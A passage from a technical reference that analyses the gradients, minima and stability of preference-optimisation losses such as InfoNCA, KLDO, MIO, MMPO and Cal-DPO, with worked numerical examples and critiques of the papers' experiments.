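The same reading works for a prompt with several rejected responses. Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and three rejected ones score 1, 0 and −2. The loss is the log-sum-exp of either all four scores or only the rejected ones, minus the chosen score.

| Response | Push, all four in the sum | Push, rejected only |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen, 3 | +0.161 | +1 |
| Rejected, 1 | −0.114 | −0.705 |
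| Rejected, 0 | −0.042 | −0.260 |
| Rejected, −2 | −0.006 | −0.035 |

In both columns, the highest-scoring rejected response gets most of the downward push. This helps because pushing down already improbable responses causes squeezing. The columns diverge as training continues. If all three rejected scores fall by 10, the push on the chosen response drops to about 0.000009 when the sum includes all four scores, but stays at 1 when it includes only the rejected ones.

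InfoNCA, which Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, developed for data where every response has a numerical rating, keeps all the responses in the sum. They imagine K responses to a prompt, one written by the best possible model and the rest by the reference model, and ask which one came from the best model. The probability that it was response i turns out to depend only on the rewards, through a softmax. InfoNCA trains the implicit rewards to reproduce these probabilities:

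loss = −Σ pᵢ sᵢ + log Σ exp sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the implicit reward of response i, and pᵢ is a soft label, computed by dividing the ratings by a temperature α and taking the softmax. With two responses and α close to zero, the better response has a label of 1 and the formula becomes DPO's.

At any higher α, InfoNCA has a finite target for the differences between scores. The negative gradient with respect to each score is its label minus its softmax weight, and it is zero when the score differences equal the rating differences divided by α. For two responses rated 8 and 6 with α = 1, the implicit rewards should end up 2 apart, which is a margin of 20 at β = 0.1. The labels are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the loss is identical to DPO with label smoothing at ε = 0.12.

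A cross-entropy against soft labels can't fall below the entropy of the labels, which is 0.365 in this example, so the loss doesn't reach zero at this point, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. An InfoNCA loss curve that levels off well above zero may therefore be a sign of success.

InfoNCA is shift invariant for each prompt, and Chen and colleagues found that, like DPO, it tends to lower the probability of all responses. They attribute this to optimising only relative scores. Their second loss, NCA, constrains each response's absolute score instead.

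With a Mistral 7B model trained on four rated responses per prompt, InfoNCA won 56.9% of comparisons with DPO. A DPO run with three times as many pairs won 58.1%, so much of the gain may come from using the extra responses. DPO trained on all six possible pairs won 48.1%.

### KLDO takes the sum over the rejected responses in a batch

A loss with only rejected responses in the sum may look like a mistake, but Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, proposed one deliberately. Their KL-divergence optimiser, KLDO, is a method for teaching models to refuse harmful requests. Paper Notes' *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, an outside summary of the work, gives the loss as

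loss = −(average of a over chosen responses) + log( average of exp b over rejected responses )

where a and b are implicit rewards. The second term is a log-sum-exp minus the logarithm of the number of rejected responses, and the loss adds it.

The formula comes from a bound that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1975. For two distributions P and Q and any function T,

KL(P‖Q) ≥ (average of T under P) − log( average of exp T under Q )

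To prove the inequality, we multiply Q by exp T and rescale the result to sum to one, which gives a new distribution Q_T. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is exactly the KL divergence from P to Q_T, which is never negative. The two sides are equal when T is log(P/Q) plus any constant.

KLDO takes P to be the distribution of chosen responses, Q the distribution of rejected ones and T the implicit reward. Its loss is minus the right-hand side, so it can't fall below −KL(P‖Q). Suppose the score could depend only on whether a response refuses or complies, and that 80% of chosen responses refuse but only 20% of rejected ones do. The KL divergence is then 0.83, so the loss can't fall below −0.83, and it reaches that minimum when the scores for refusing and complying differ by a finite amount, 2.77.

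This protection requires the two distributions to overlap in a way that prevents the model from separating them. But a response of several hundred tokens almost never appears twice in a training set. If the model can distinguish each text, it can give every chosen response a score of K and every rejected response a score of −K, for a loss of −2K. Only the probability limit on the chosen side limits K. The KL divergence is infinite when measured on the sample rather than on the underlying distributions.

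KLDO's intended data make this more likely. Haldar and colleagues recommend compliance–refusal datasets over ordinary preference data. If the chosen response to a harmful prompt is nearly always a refusal and the rejected one nearly never is, the two distributions hardly overlap even before sampling, so the floor on the loss is very low.

The free constant in the bound is another weakness. Adding the same number to every score in the batch leaves KLDO's loss unchanged, so all the responses' scores can fall together, as they can under DPO.

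### What to look for in a KLDO implementation

The size of the group over which the code averages exp b matters most. If each processor holds one rejected response and takes the logarithm before results are combined, KLDO reduces to minus the margin for every pair, however many processors there are. Gathering the rejected scores first restores the intended formula, but the downward weights still sum to one, so a separable batch has no finite target either.

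A group with several responses can still behave as if it had only one. If four rejected responses score 0, −4, −5 and −6, the first gets 97% of the gradient that lowers their scores.

The gradient calculation also differs from the plain formula. Paper Notes reports that KLDO corrects for bias with a moving average, in the style of the Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), a 2018 method built on the same bound. The gradient of the log term is the gradient of the average exponential divided by that average. City University of Hong Kong's *Mutual Information Estimation* explains that this ratio varies widely when the batch is small, especially if the denominator is also small, so MINE divides by a moving average of past batches instead.

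The moving average also slows a runaway fall in the rejected scores, but doesn't stop it. Suppose the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step. If all the rejected scores are falling by 0.005 per step, the moving average is about twice the current value, which halves the downward push. If they fall by more than 0.01 per step, the average lags further and further behind, and the push weakens until the fall slows. But a steady fall just under 0.01 per step can continue indefinitely. After 10,000 steps the scores would be about 100 lower, which at β = 0.1 is a log-ratio of −1,000. The moving average doesn't affect the upward push on the chosen responses.

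Some code also sets a minimum on the average exponential to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Once the average falls below that minimum, the loss stops pushing the rejected responses down but still pushes the chosen ones up at full strength. This clamp improves stability more than subtracting the maximum does, although it is only meant to prevent a numerical error.

The clearest sign that the model is separating individual texts is a training loss that keeps falling while the same loss on held-out pairs jumps by tens of units. For example, if training has driven scores to ±50 and one held-out rejected response in a batch of 100 scores +50, the log term is at least 50 − log 100, or 45.4.

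### What happened in mutual-information estimation

Before KLDO, researchers had encountered these problems when estimating mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Mutual information is a KL divergence, so MINE can estimate it by training T as a neural network. In *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, Choi and Lee (2020) tracked such a network's outputs during training.

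The test problem was deliberately easy. A variable takes one of N values with equal probability, and the network must distinguish pairs of identical values from pairs drawn at random. The true mutual information is log N. With batches of 100, MINE's estimate converged, but the two averages it is calculated from kept drifting in parallel, because adding a constant to the network's output shifts both equally and leaves their difference unchanged. The loss curve was therefore flat while the network's outputs were still changing. Shift invariance permits the same drift in a preference loss.

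With batches of 32, the estimate diverged. Choi and Lee trace this to pairs of different values, which occur only inside the log term. The loss pushes the outputs for these pairs down every time they appear and never pushes them up. The same is true of rejected responses under KLDO.

A related formula, NWJ (after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan), replaces the log term with the average of exp(T − 1). It has no free constant and did not drift in tests, but its outputs exploded with the smaller batches.

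To fix this, they added a penalty of λ times the squared distance between the log term and a fixed constant such as zero. The penalty stopped the drift and kept the outputs bounded at a batch size of 32. In KLDO, the same penalty would give the log term a finite target. On a separable batch, the downward push on the term would reverse once the term fell below −1/(2λ), which is −5 for λ = 0.1. The chosen scores would still rise, but only up to the limit on their probabilities.

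Larger batches are a less practical solution. Choi and Lee cite proofs that the batch size needed to control MINE's variance grows exponentially with the true mutual information. As a rough example for KLDO, if the rejected scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4, responses about four standard deviations above the mean dominate the average of exp b. Only about one response in 30,000 scores that high, so a batch of 128 will almost never include one. The estimate is therefore too low in most batches and jumps when one appears.

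Kitazawa (2024), in *α-Divergence Loss Function for Neural Density Ratio Estimation*, lists much the same problems for the wider family of methods that estimate the ratio of two distributions: overfitting when the loss has no lower bound, biased gradients from small batches, and a need for many samples when the target is a KL divergence.

Many people in that field instead use InfoNCE, the estimator InfoNCA is named after. It includes the matching pair in the sum along with the others, as DPO does with the chosen response. Choi and Lee describe InfoNCE as stable, but its estimates cannot exceed log N, where N is the batch size. This ceiling is a defect in an estimator, but training with a preference loss doesn't require the value of the divergence, and there the ceiling bounds the loss from below.

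### Whether an unbounded divergence separates responses better

Haldar and colleagues argue for an unbounded loss by interpreting each preference loss as an estimate of some divergence between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. In their slides, KTO corresponds to total variation, and BCO, which trains the implicit reward to classify individual responses as good or bad, corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both divergences have a maximum, so once the distributions are far apart, moving them further apart barely changes either one, whereas the KL divergence keeps growing. DPO's divergence also levels off. They conclude that KL is the best choice for refusal training, where safe and harmful answers should be as far apart as possible.

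Paper Notes gives these results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Separation is the distance between the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts. AdvBench and SALAD are collections of harmful requests, and the attack columns show how often the model complied.

| Loss | Separation | AdvBench attacks | SALAD attacks | Overall robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.10 | 4.62% | 59.13% | 5.59 |
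| KTO | 4.25 | 0.96% | 56.90% | 41.83 |
| BCO | 11.77 | 0.58% | 45.42% | 76.01 |
| KLDO | 9.19 | 0.19% | 49.78% | 92.04 |

KLDO had the best average rank over five models, 1.4 against 1.6 for BCO and 3.8 for DPO, and lost nothing on two tests of general helpfulness. The comparison with BCO doesn't support the theory, because BCO separated the prompts more on this model and resisted more of the SALAD attacks, even though its divergence has a maximum. The choice of data mattered more than the choice between KLDO and BCO. Training KLDO on ordinary preference data instead of compliance–refusal data cut its overall score from 92 to 61 on Qwen and from 95 to 31 on a Llama model.

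A gradient that doesn't shrink will also move a model further from its reference in the same number of steps, and this alone could produce more separation. Comparing KLDO and DPO at the same KL divergence from the reference model would help distinguish the two explanations.

In *f-GRPO and Beyond*, Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested six divergences on compliance–refusal data with one general recipe. Substituting their choices into the recipe gives simple losses in a and b, so the fourth check is easy to apply. The last two columns show average robustness scores for the 7- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

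| Divergence | Loss | Push on a rejected score as it falls | Without overlap | 7B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson χ² | −a + b + b²/4 | reverses at −2 | infinite | 84.0 | 60.9 |
| Reverse KL | exp(−a) + b − 1 | constant | infinite | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Total variation | ½σ(b) − ½σ(a) | fades | finite | 69.3 | 57.4 |
| Hellinger | exp(−a) + exp(b) − 2 | fades | finite | 65.2 | 74.8 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −log σ(a) − log σ(−b) − 2 log 2 | fades | finite | 57.8 | 61.2 |
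| KL | −a + exp(b − 1) | fades | infinite | 53.7 | 47.3 |

All six divergences beat DPO, which scored 37.5 and 27.6 on the two models. But KL came last of the six on both models, behind all three divergences that have a maximum. This does not directly test KLDO, because the KL loss here is the NWJ formula, which lacks the logarithm. As a result, its push on rejected responses fades, unlike KLDO's.

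Neither an infinite divergence nor a bounded loss therefore predicts robustness. The reverse KL loss pushes rejected responses down at a constant rate with no lower limit, and it did very well on both models. The χ² loss has a finite target for the rejected score and did best on the larger model. An unbounded loss can evidently produce a good model if training stops in time, but it may still weaken instruction following. On the larger model, reverse KL had the lowest IFEval score of all the losses trained directly on preference data, 51.9% against 54.8% for DPO.

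### Replacing the bound with a Jensen–Shannon form

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO is a Donsker–Varadhan estimate and inherits that estimate's instability. They start from the Donsker–Varadhan bound and replace the average inside the logarithm with an average over an equal mixture of chosen and rejected responses. With one response of each kind, this gives DPO's formula.

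The mixture is the step that matters for stability, because it puts the chosen response inside the sum. This bounds DPO's loss from below and keeps its gradient with respect to each response's log-probability from exceeding β in size. MINE's loss has neither property, so its known problems don't necessarily apply to DPO. Lv and colleagues also say that MINE can't exceed the logarithm of the number of negative samples, but according to Choi and Lee, that upper bound applies to InfoNCE.

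The experiment on gradient noise has the same limitation. It used small networks trained to estimate the mutual information of two correlated Gaussian variables with one negative sample. A Jensen–Shannon estimator had much lower gradient variance than MINE, though it was not consistently more accurate. With a single negative sample, MINE's formula is just the difference between two outputs, which corresponds to −a + b and not to DPO. The experiment is good evidence against using KLDO with very small batches, but it provides little evidence about DPO.

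The loss they propose, mutual information optimisation (MIO), is interesting for a different reason. With u and v for the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

loss = log(1 + exp(−u)) + ½ log(1 + exp u) + ½ log(1 + exp v)

Each response has its own terms, so lowering both log-ratios by the same amount now changes the loss. The push on the chosen log-ratio is 1 − 1.5σ(u), which is zero when u = log 2, so the loss has a finite target for a chosen response: twice its likelihood under the reference model. The push on the rejected log-ratio is −½σ(v), which shrinks towards zero as v falls but never changes sign. The next table compares these pushes with DPO's at β = 0.1.

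| Log-ratios, chosen and rejected | DPO, chosen | DPO, rejected | MIO, chosen | MIO, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | +0.050 | −0.050 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| −10 and −40 | +0.005 | −0.005 | +1.00 | −2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 5 and −5 | +0.027 | −0.027 | −0.49 | −0.003 |

In the running example, where DPO's gradient is almost zero, MIO's gradient would push the likelihood of the chosen response back up at nearly full strength and leave the rejected one alone. This agrees with the training results of Lv and colleagues, in which DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses, while MIO raised that of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one. They also report that MIO matched or outperformed other methods on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

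Doubling the probability of a 200-token response raises its log-probability by only about 0.0035 per token. MIO therefore keeps chosen responses close to the reference level and creates nearly all of the margin by making rejected ones less likely. The loss starts at 1.386 and can't fall below 0.955, so a curve that levels off near 1 indicates success.

The formula is the same as the pairwise NCA loss with β set to 1, which Chen and colleagues derived a year earlier without using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The loss protects against a fall in the chosen response's probability because it has separate terms for that response, whichever divergence is used to justify them.

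## Worked check: why marginal-likelihood preference optimisation is stable

MMPO is a good loss for practising the four checks because it is probably stable, but for a different reason from the one Najafi and Fyshe give. They say that MMPO doesn't need a calibration term like the one in Cal-DPO. They argue that normalising the scores within each batch and the subtraction inside the log-sum-exp keep the scores from growing without limit. The code printed in their paper suggests a simpler reason. The two terms of the loss add up to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and the rejected response has no effect on training.

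### The marginal-likelihood argument

Maximum marginal likelihood trains a model when the data contain a result but not the steps that led to it. Researchers have used it for models that write programs, where the data may contain only the program's intended output. Many programs could produce that output, so training raises their total probability.

MMPO treats the model's response as the hidden step. For a prompt x and a desired result y, it sums over every response z that the model might write:

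P(y|x) = Σ_z π(z|x) P*(y|x, z)

P* is the probability of the desired result given response z. It is unknown, so Najafi and Fyshe borrow a substitute from RLHF. The goal of RLHF equals the average of

R(z) = r(z) + β log π_ref(z|x)

plus β times the model's entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over responses. They drop the entropy and make P* proportional to exp(R), so training maximises

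log Σ_z π(z|x) exp(R(z))

Because it drops the entropy, the ideal form of MMPO's objective gives no reason to expect scores to settle. The sum is an average of exp(R) under the model's probabilities, so it is largest when the model puts all its probability on the response with the highest R. The log-probability of every other response then falls to minus infinity. In RLHF, the entropy prevents this, and the optimal model keeps some probability on every response that the reference model can generate.

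Nobody can compute the full sum, so Najafi and Fyshe keep two of its terms, one for each response in a preference pair. The score of a response is its log-probability under the trained model plus R. With a for the chosen response's score and b for the rejected one's, the objective becomes log(exp a + exp b). Their main theorem gives its gradient:

σ(a − b) × gradient of the chosen log-probability + σ(b − a) × gradient of the rejected log-probability

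The two factors are the softmax weights of a log-sum-exp. The chosen response gets the larger weight if it has the higher score. Najafi and Fyshe conclude from this that the objective implicitly optimises preferences. The rejected response's weight is also positive, so training raises its score too, but by less.

This conclusion depends on the theorem's assumption that the chosen response scores at least as high as the rejected one. Najafi and Fyshe write that using log-sum-exp implies this assumption, but the library routine subtracts whichever score is larger, so it works in either order. In the running example, the log-probabilities start at −200 for the chosen response and −150 for the rejected one, so nearly all of the gradient raises the rejected response.

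Such pairs are common. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested four preference-trained models, including Zephyr-7B-DPO and Llama 2 7B Chat. On pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset, the models gave the chosen response the higher log-probability only 40% to 42% of the time. This is partly because chosen responses are usually longer, which lowers their total log-probability. Averaging over tokens raised the figure to 53% or 54%.

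Training on the log-sum-exp alone would also widen the gap between two responses ranked in the wrong order. If training could change the two log-probabilities independently, the gap a − b would change at a rate of σ(a − b) − σ(b − a), which has the same sign as the gap. Equal scores would stay equal, but any other gap would grow, whereas a loss with a finite target would move the gap towards that target.

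### The two terms cancel

Najafi and Fyshe add a second term to enforce the right order. It has the form of the DPO loss, but it uses MMPO's scores in place of implicit rewards. They have no reward function either, so the code replaces R with the batch-normalised term described earlier, which combines the reference log-probability with a fixed bonus. The last two lines of the calculation then give

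loss = −log(exp a + exp b) − log σ(a − b)

Write L for log(exp a + exp b). The log-sigmoid identity from the start of this reference says that log σ(a − b) = a − L. Substituting it gives

loss = −L − (a − L) = −a

The chosen score a is the chosen response's log-probability under the trained model plus its normalised term, which training cannot change:

loss = −(log-probability of the chosen response) − constant

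This loss has exactly the same gradient as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. β, the bonus and the normalisation appear only in the constant, so they can shift the reported loss by up to 1 but do not affect the model.

The running example confirms the algebra. After some training, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are −210 and −190. Adding the normalised terms, 0.83 and 0.74, gives scores of −209.17 and −189.26. The first term of the loss is 189.26 and the second is 19.91, so they sum to 209.17, which is minus the chosen score. The pushes on the two log-probabilities cancel in the same way.

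| Term | Push on chosen | Push on rejected |
|---|---|---|
| −log(exp a + exp b) | +0.000000002 | +1 |
| −log σ(a − b) | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | +1 | 0 |

A reader can repeat this in PyTorch without a language model by entering −210 and −190 as trainable numbers, adding any two constants between 0 and 1, and computing the two terms and their gradients. Apart from rounding, the gradients are −1 for the chosen number and 0 for the rejected one, which match the pushes in the table with their signs reversed.

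The cancellation requires the two terms to have equal weight. If the second term has coefficient c, the loss is −ca − (1 − c)L. The next table gives the pushes for the same pair at four values of c.

| Coefficient c | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Resulting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | +1 | log-sum-exp only |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | raises both responses |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response |
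| 2 | +2 | −1 | supervised fine-tuning plus a preference loss |

Once the chosen score is 20 ahead, the pushes in all four versions are almost exactly +1 and 0. The versions differ only on pairs that are nearly tied or in the wrong order, where the model still has a preference to learn. A coefficient above 1 would make MMPO a genuine preference loss.

The March 2026 conference version has the same two terms as the October 2025 preprint. The ACL Anthology's record for Najafi and Fyshe includes the paper and a checklist but no code, and there seems to be no public implementation or published reply that changes the result.

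### Applying the four checks

The loss has no finite target for the margin, because it pushes the chosen log-probability up at every margin and ignores the rejected one. But the log-probability is at most 0 and the normalised term at most 1, so the chosen score is at most 1 and the loss is at least −1. The push also weakens as the chosen log-probability rises, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

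The loss is not shift invariant, since it rises by 50 if the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fall by 50. In a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, the chosen log-probability changes by η|g_c|², where η is the learning rate and g_c is the gradient of that log-probability. This change is never negative, so a pair's own update can't cause likelihood displacement.

The rejected log-probability changes by η g_c·g_r, where g_r is its gradient. This change is often positive. With the two gradients from the earlier example of displacement and η = 1, supervised fine-tuning raises the chosen log-probability by 1 and the rejected one by 1.6, so the margin shrinks by 0.6. The margin shrinks under MMPO in the same condition that makes chosen responses lose probability under DPO.

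The other two checks rule out the reasons that Najafi and Fyshe give. The normalisation acts on a constant, which drops out of the gradient. The loss subtracts one log-sum-exp and, inside the DPO-style term, adds an identical one. It isn't entirely clear which subtraction they mean. If they mean subtracting the largest score, that changes no gradient, and if they mean the difference a − b inside the theorem's weights, the second term removes those weights from the total.

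MMPO therefore has the stability of supervised fine-tuning, which never directly lowers the probability of either response in a pair. MMPO can still overfit. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its win rate against the starting model reached 62% to 67% within two epochs, then fell to between 51% and 54% by the fifth.

The printed loss also wastes computation. For every pair, the code needs log-probabilities for two responses under two models, whereas supervised fine-tuning gets the same gradient from one response under one model.

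### The experiments

Najafi and Fyshe trained four models with MMPO, DPO and SimPO: SmolLM2 with 135 million and 360 million parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B. They updated all the weights of the SmolLM2 models but used LoRA for the Llama models. The data combined 12,359 pairs from Orca DPO Pairs with 61,135 from UltraFeedback.

They measured general ability as average accuracy on ten tests of language understanding and common sense. They measured preference learning as the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against the model before preference training, with two language models as judges. The next table gives results, in percent, for two checkpoints of each method, the one with the highest accuracy and the one with the highest win rate across all five epochs at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5.

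| Model | Loss | Highest accuracy | Win rate at that checkpoint | Highest win rate | Accuracy at that checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | MMPO | 34.44 | 61.86 | 68.09 | 34.08 |
| | DPO | 33.05 | 6.21 | 16.29 | 32.79 |
| SmolLM2 360M | MMPO | 36.58 | 66.47 | 67.50 | 36.53 |
| | DPO | 36.62 | 57.06 | 71.80 | 35.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMPO | 46.69 | 64.03 | 67.32 | 43.93 |
| | DPO | 47.67 | 46.57 | 51.45 | 43.74 |
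| Llama 3 8B | MMPO | 56.36 | 57.11 | 63.37 | 54.77 |
| | DPO | 59.19 | 64.01 | 64.53 | 57.40 |

MMPO performs far better on the smallest model and has a clearly higher win rate on the 1B model. On the 360M model, DPO reaches a higher win rate but loses about 1.5 points of accuracy. On the 8B model, DPO scores higher on every measure. Najafi and Fyshe note that they trained the 8B model under tighter constraints, with LoRA on the attention layers only and an 8-bit optimiser, and suggest trying full training.

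The 8B comparison also changed between versions of the paper. In the preprint, which used a single judge, MMPO's best win rate was slightly higher than DPO's, at 66.5% against 65.9%. In the later version, which used two different judges, DPO leads by 64.5% to 63.4%. Gaps of about a point are too small to rank the two losses.

These results are plausible for supervised fine-tuning. The UltraFeedback pairs contain responses that GPT-4 rated highly, and a small model can learn a lot by imitating them. A larger model that already writes decent answers has less to gain from imitation. Supervised fine-tuning likewise scored slightly below DPO in the IFEval tests by Xu and colleagues on models of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

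DPO's collapse on the smallest model needs a different explanation. Its win rate of 6% means that training badly damaged the model. For DPO on the 135M and 1B models, Najafi and Fyshe selected a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times the lowest rate they tried. DPO usually needs low learning rates, as Lambert recounts, whereas supervised fine-tuning tolerates higher ones. Najafi and Fyshe chose the settings by how often the chosen response scored above the rejected one on held-out pairs, and a model can do well on that measure while writing poor text.

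The same measure could have skewed the tuning of MMPO. MMPO's scores include the bonus, so a larger bonus for chosen responses raises the measured accuracy without changing the model. The search covered bonuses from 0 to 1 and selected 0.9 for all four models. A smaller β has a similar effect, because the bonus then makes up more of the normalised term. The tuning favoured the smallest β, but it did so for DPO and SimPO as well.

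### Robustness to β

MMPO's results barely changed with β. On the 360M model, for example, its win rate climbed to between 65% and 67% across β values. DPO was much more sensitive to β. On the 1B model, its win rate fell from 44.7% to 11.8% over five epochs at β = 0.01, but reached 51.4% late in training at β = 0.05.

This is expected from the algebra, since β has no effect on the gradient of the printed loss. The three MMPO runs for each model are then repeats of the same run, and any differences between them come from chance. The comparison with DPO is also uninformative, because a method will always look robust to a setting that has no effect on it. The learning rate is the setting that matters for MMPO, and the paper reports no comparable sweep over it.

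The near-invariance is weak evidence for the cancellation, however, because the normalisation removes most of β's influence even if the two terms don't cancel.

Training without the normalisation at several values of β would distinguish between the two explanations. β would still have no effect if the terms cancel, but could change the scores by tens of units if they don't. In the running example, raising β from 0.01 to 0.5 would change the reference terms' contribution to a − b from −0.5 to −25.

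### What the ablations can and cannot settle

Najafi and Fyshe also trained the 360M model with four modified versions of the loss, all at β = 0.05. The next table compares their results with the effect each change should have on the printed loss.

| Change | Effect on the gradient of the printed loss | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the normalisation | none | lower peak | slightly higher |
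| Remove the DPO-style term | raises whichever response scores higher | lower peak | slightly higher |
| Average log-probabilities over tokens | gives long responses less weight | higher | little change |
| Add an entropy bonus | also rewards spreading probability over tokens | lower | lower |

The first row doesn't fit the algebra. Removing the normalisation changes the constant in the loss but not the gradient, so the two runs should produce the same model. The difference may be ordinary variation between runs. A different random seed or order of examples would be enough to cause it, and rounding can make two runs diverge even with the same seed. The win rates also depend on the judges and on which checkpoint is chosen as best. Alternatively, the code used in the experiments may differ from the printed listing, for instance in the weight of one of the terms, in which case the cancellation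 wouldn't apply to the trained models. The paper shows one training curve per version and gives no spread over seeds, so its results can't distinguish these explanations.

Without the DPO-style term, only the log-sum-exp is left, and the model learns to imitate the rejected response in pairs like the running example. If the training pairs resemble those from AlpacaFarm, this happens in more than half of them. Yet the win rate rose slightly without the term. Najafi and Fyshe take this increase as evidence that the log-sum-exp carries a strong preference signal of its own. The theorem supports that interpretation only for pairs that start in the right order.

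It seems more likely that both responses in most pairs are better than what a 360-million-parameter model writes by itself, so imitating either one helps. If so, most of MMPO's gain in win rate comes from the quality of the responses in the dataset, and the preference labels contribute little. Fine-tuning the same model on the rejected responses alone could test this.

Najafi and Fyshe caution that the entropy result doesn't make RLHF's full KL penalty irrelevant, because the reference model still contributes to MMPO's scores. In the printed loss, however, that contribution is a constant, so the loss doesn't keep the trained model close to the reference. Any closeness comes from the learning rate, the number of steps and, for the Llama models, the limits that LoRA places on the update.

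The experiments lack the most useful baseline, which is supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses with the same learning rate and order of examples. If the listing matches the code, that run should reproduce MMPO's results up to rounding. MMPO's ranking accuracy should also barely rise during training. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning several models on preferred responses hardly improved how often they ranked those responses above the rejected ones, since such training contains no information about relative quality. Someone with access to the original code could run a simpler test by replacing every rejected response with random text. Under the printed loss, this should produce the same trained model.

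## Adding a calibration term

A calibration term ties each response's own implicit reward to a specified value. Najafi and Fyshe present MMPO as a way to avoid using one.

Calibration more often describes confidence. A model is calibrated in that sense if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses this sense and argues that DPO makes models overconfident because it trains them to rank responses rather than assign them accurate probabilities. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a match of scale, defining an implicit reward as calibrated if the log-ratio of every response in the data equals its true reward divided by β. A model that meets this definition can still be overconfident.

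### Cal-DPO's loss and its minimum

Preference data rarely include true rewards, so Xiao and colleagues assign a reward of 1/2 to every chosen response and −1/2 to every rejected one. With u and v for the chosen and rejected log-ratios and m = u − v for the margin, the loss is

loss = −log σ(m) + (u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))²

The first term is DPO's loss with β fixed at 1, so β only sets the targets in the two squares. If training could set u and v freely, the derivatives would be zero when

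σ(−m) = 2(u − 1/(2β))

−σ(−m) = 2(v + 1/(2β))

Adding the two equations gives u + v = 0, and subtracting them gives

m = 1/β + σ(−m)

The margin at the minimum is 1.23 for β = 1 and 10.00005 for β = 0.1. The loss is strictly convex in u and v, so this is its only minimum, and training returns to it from any direction. Cal-DPO therefore has a finite target for each response as well as for the margin. Unless β is close to 1, in training logs that multiply log-ratios by β, "rewards/chosen" should level off near 0.5, "rewards/rejected" near −0.5 and "rewards/margins" near 1.

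The logistic term hardly matters when β is small. Its push on either log-ratio never exceeds 1, whereas the squares start with a push of 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1. What remains is regression, and a little algebra shows which kind:

(u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))² = ½(m − 1/β)² + ½(u + v)²

Cal-DPO's calibration term has two parts. The first is IPO's squared error with a margin target of 1/β. The second removes shift invariance by penalising joint drift of the two log-ratios. At small β, Cal-DPO is IPO with a penalty on the absolute level of the log-ratios.

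In the running example, the log-ratios are −10 and −40, and at β = 0.1 their targets are +5 and −5. The squared errors are 15² and 35², which sum to a loss of 1,450. The gradients that raise the chosen and rejected log-ratios have magnitudes of 30 and 70. Cal-DPO would therefore raise both log-ratios and shrink the margin from 30 towards 10, while DPO would keep widening it very slowly.

The outcome depends heavily on β.

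| β | Targets | Target margin | Push on chosen at −10 | Push on rejected at −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.5 | 1.23 | +21 | +79 |
| 0.1 | ±5 | 10 | +30 | +70 |
| 0.01 | ±50 | 100 | +120 | −20 |
| 0.001 | ±500 | 1,000 | +1,020 | −920 |

At β = 0.001, the chosen response can't reach its target, because the reference model gives it a log-probability of −200 and its log-ratio therefore can't rise above 200. The loss also controls the level only weakly at this setting. The margin part supplies 970 of the push of 1,020 on the chosen response, and the penalty on joint drift supplies only 50. At the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero, the penalty contributes nothing at any β, so the pushes on the two responses are equal and opposite, as in DPO.

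Lowering β also makes the gradient larger in Cal-DPO, the reverse of its effect in DPO. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to each response's log-probability has a magnitude of about 1/β in Cal-DPO and β/2 in DPO. At β = 0.001 the two differ by a factor of two million. An adaptive optimiser compensates for most of this difference, but gradient clipping or plain gradient descent would affect the two losses differently.

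Xiao and colleagues describe Cal-DPO as needing no extra settings, so β has to set both the targets and the strength of the calibration term. *Antigen-specific Antibody Multi-modal Foundation Model for Functional Antibody Design* (2026), which applies Cal-DPO to protein design, uses a separate target M and weight λ instead. The paper's printed formula also applies a log-sigmoid to each implicit reward. This may be a misprint, but code that followed it would have no finite target for the chosen response's reward, because the term keeps improving as that reward rises.

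### From true rewards to fixed values

Xiao and colleagues analyse a version of the Cal-DPO loss that uses true rewards and averages over all the responses the reference model can write. They prove that this version is an upper bound on the RLHF objective, up to a constant, and conclude that Cal-DPO, DPO and RLHF all reach the same best model given enough data and a large enough model. There are two gaps between this result and the loss that people train with.

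The fixed values discard the strength of each preference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that in about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, the ratings of the two responses differ by less than one point. Cal-DPO gives such a pair the same targets as one in which the chosen response is far better. If each response appeared in many comparisons, the fixed values would reflect preference strength on average. A response that won a fraction p of its comparisons would have an average target of (p − ½)/β, so its implicit reward would become its win rate minus one half. But the version of UltraFeedback that Xiao and colleagues used has one pair per prompt, so p can only be 0 or 1.

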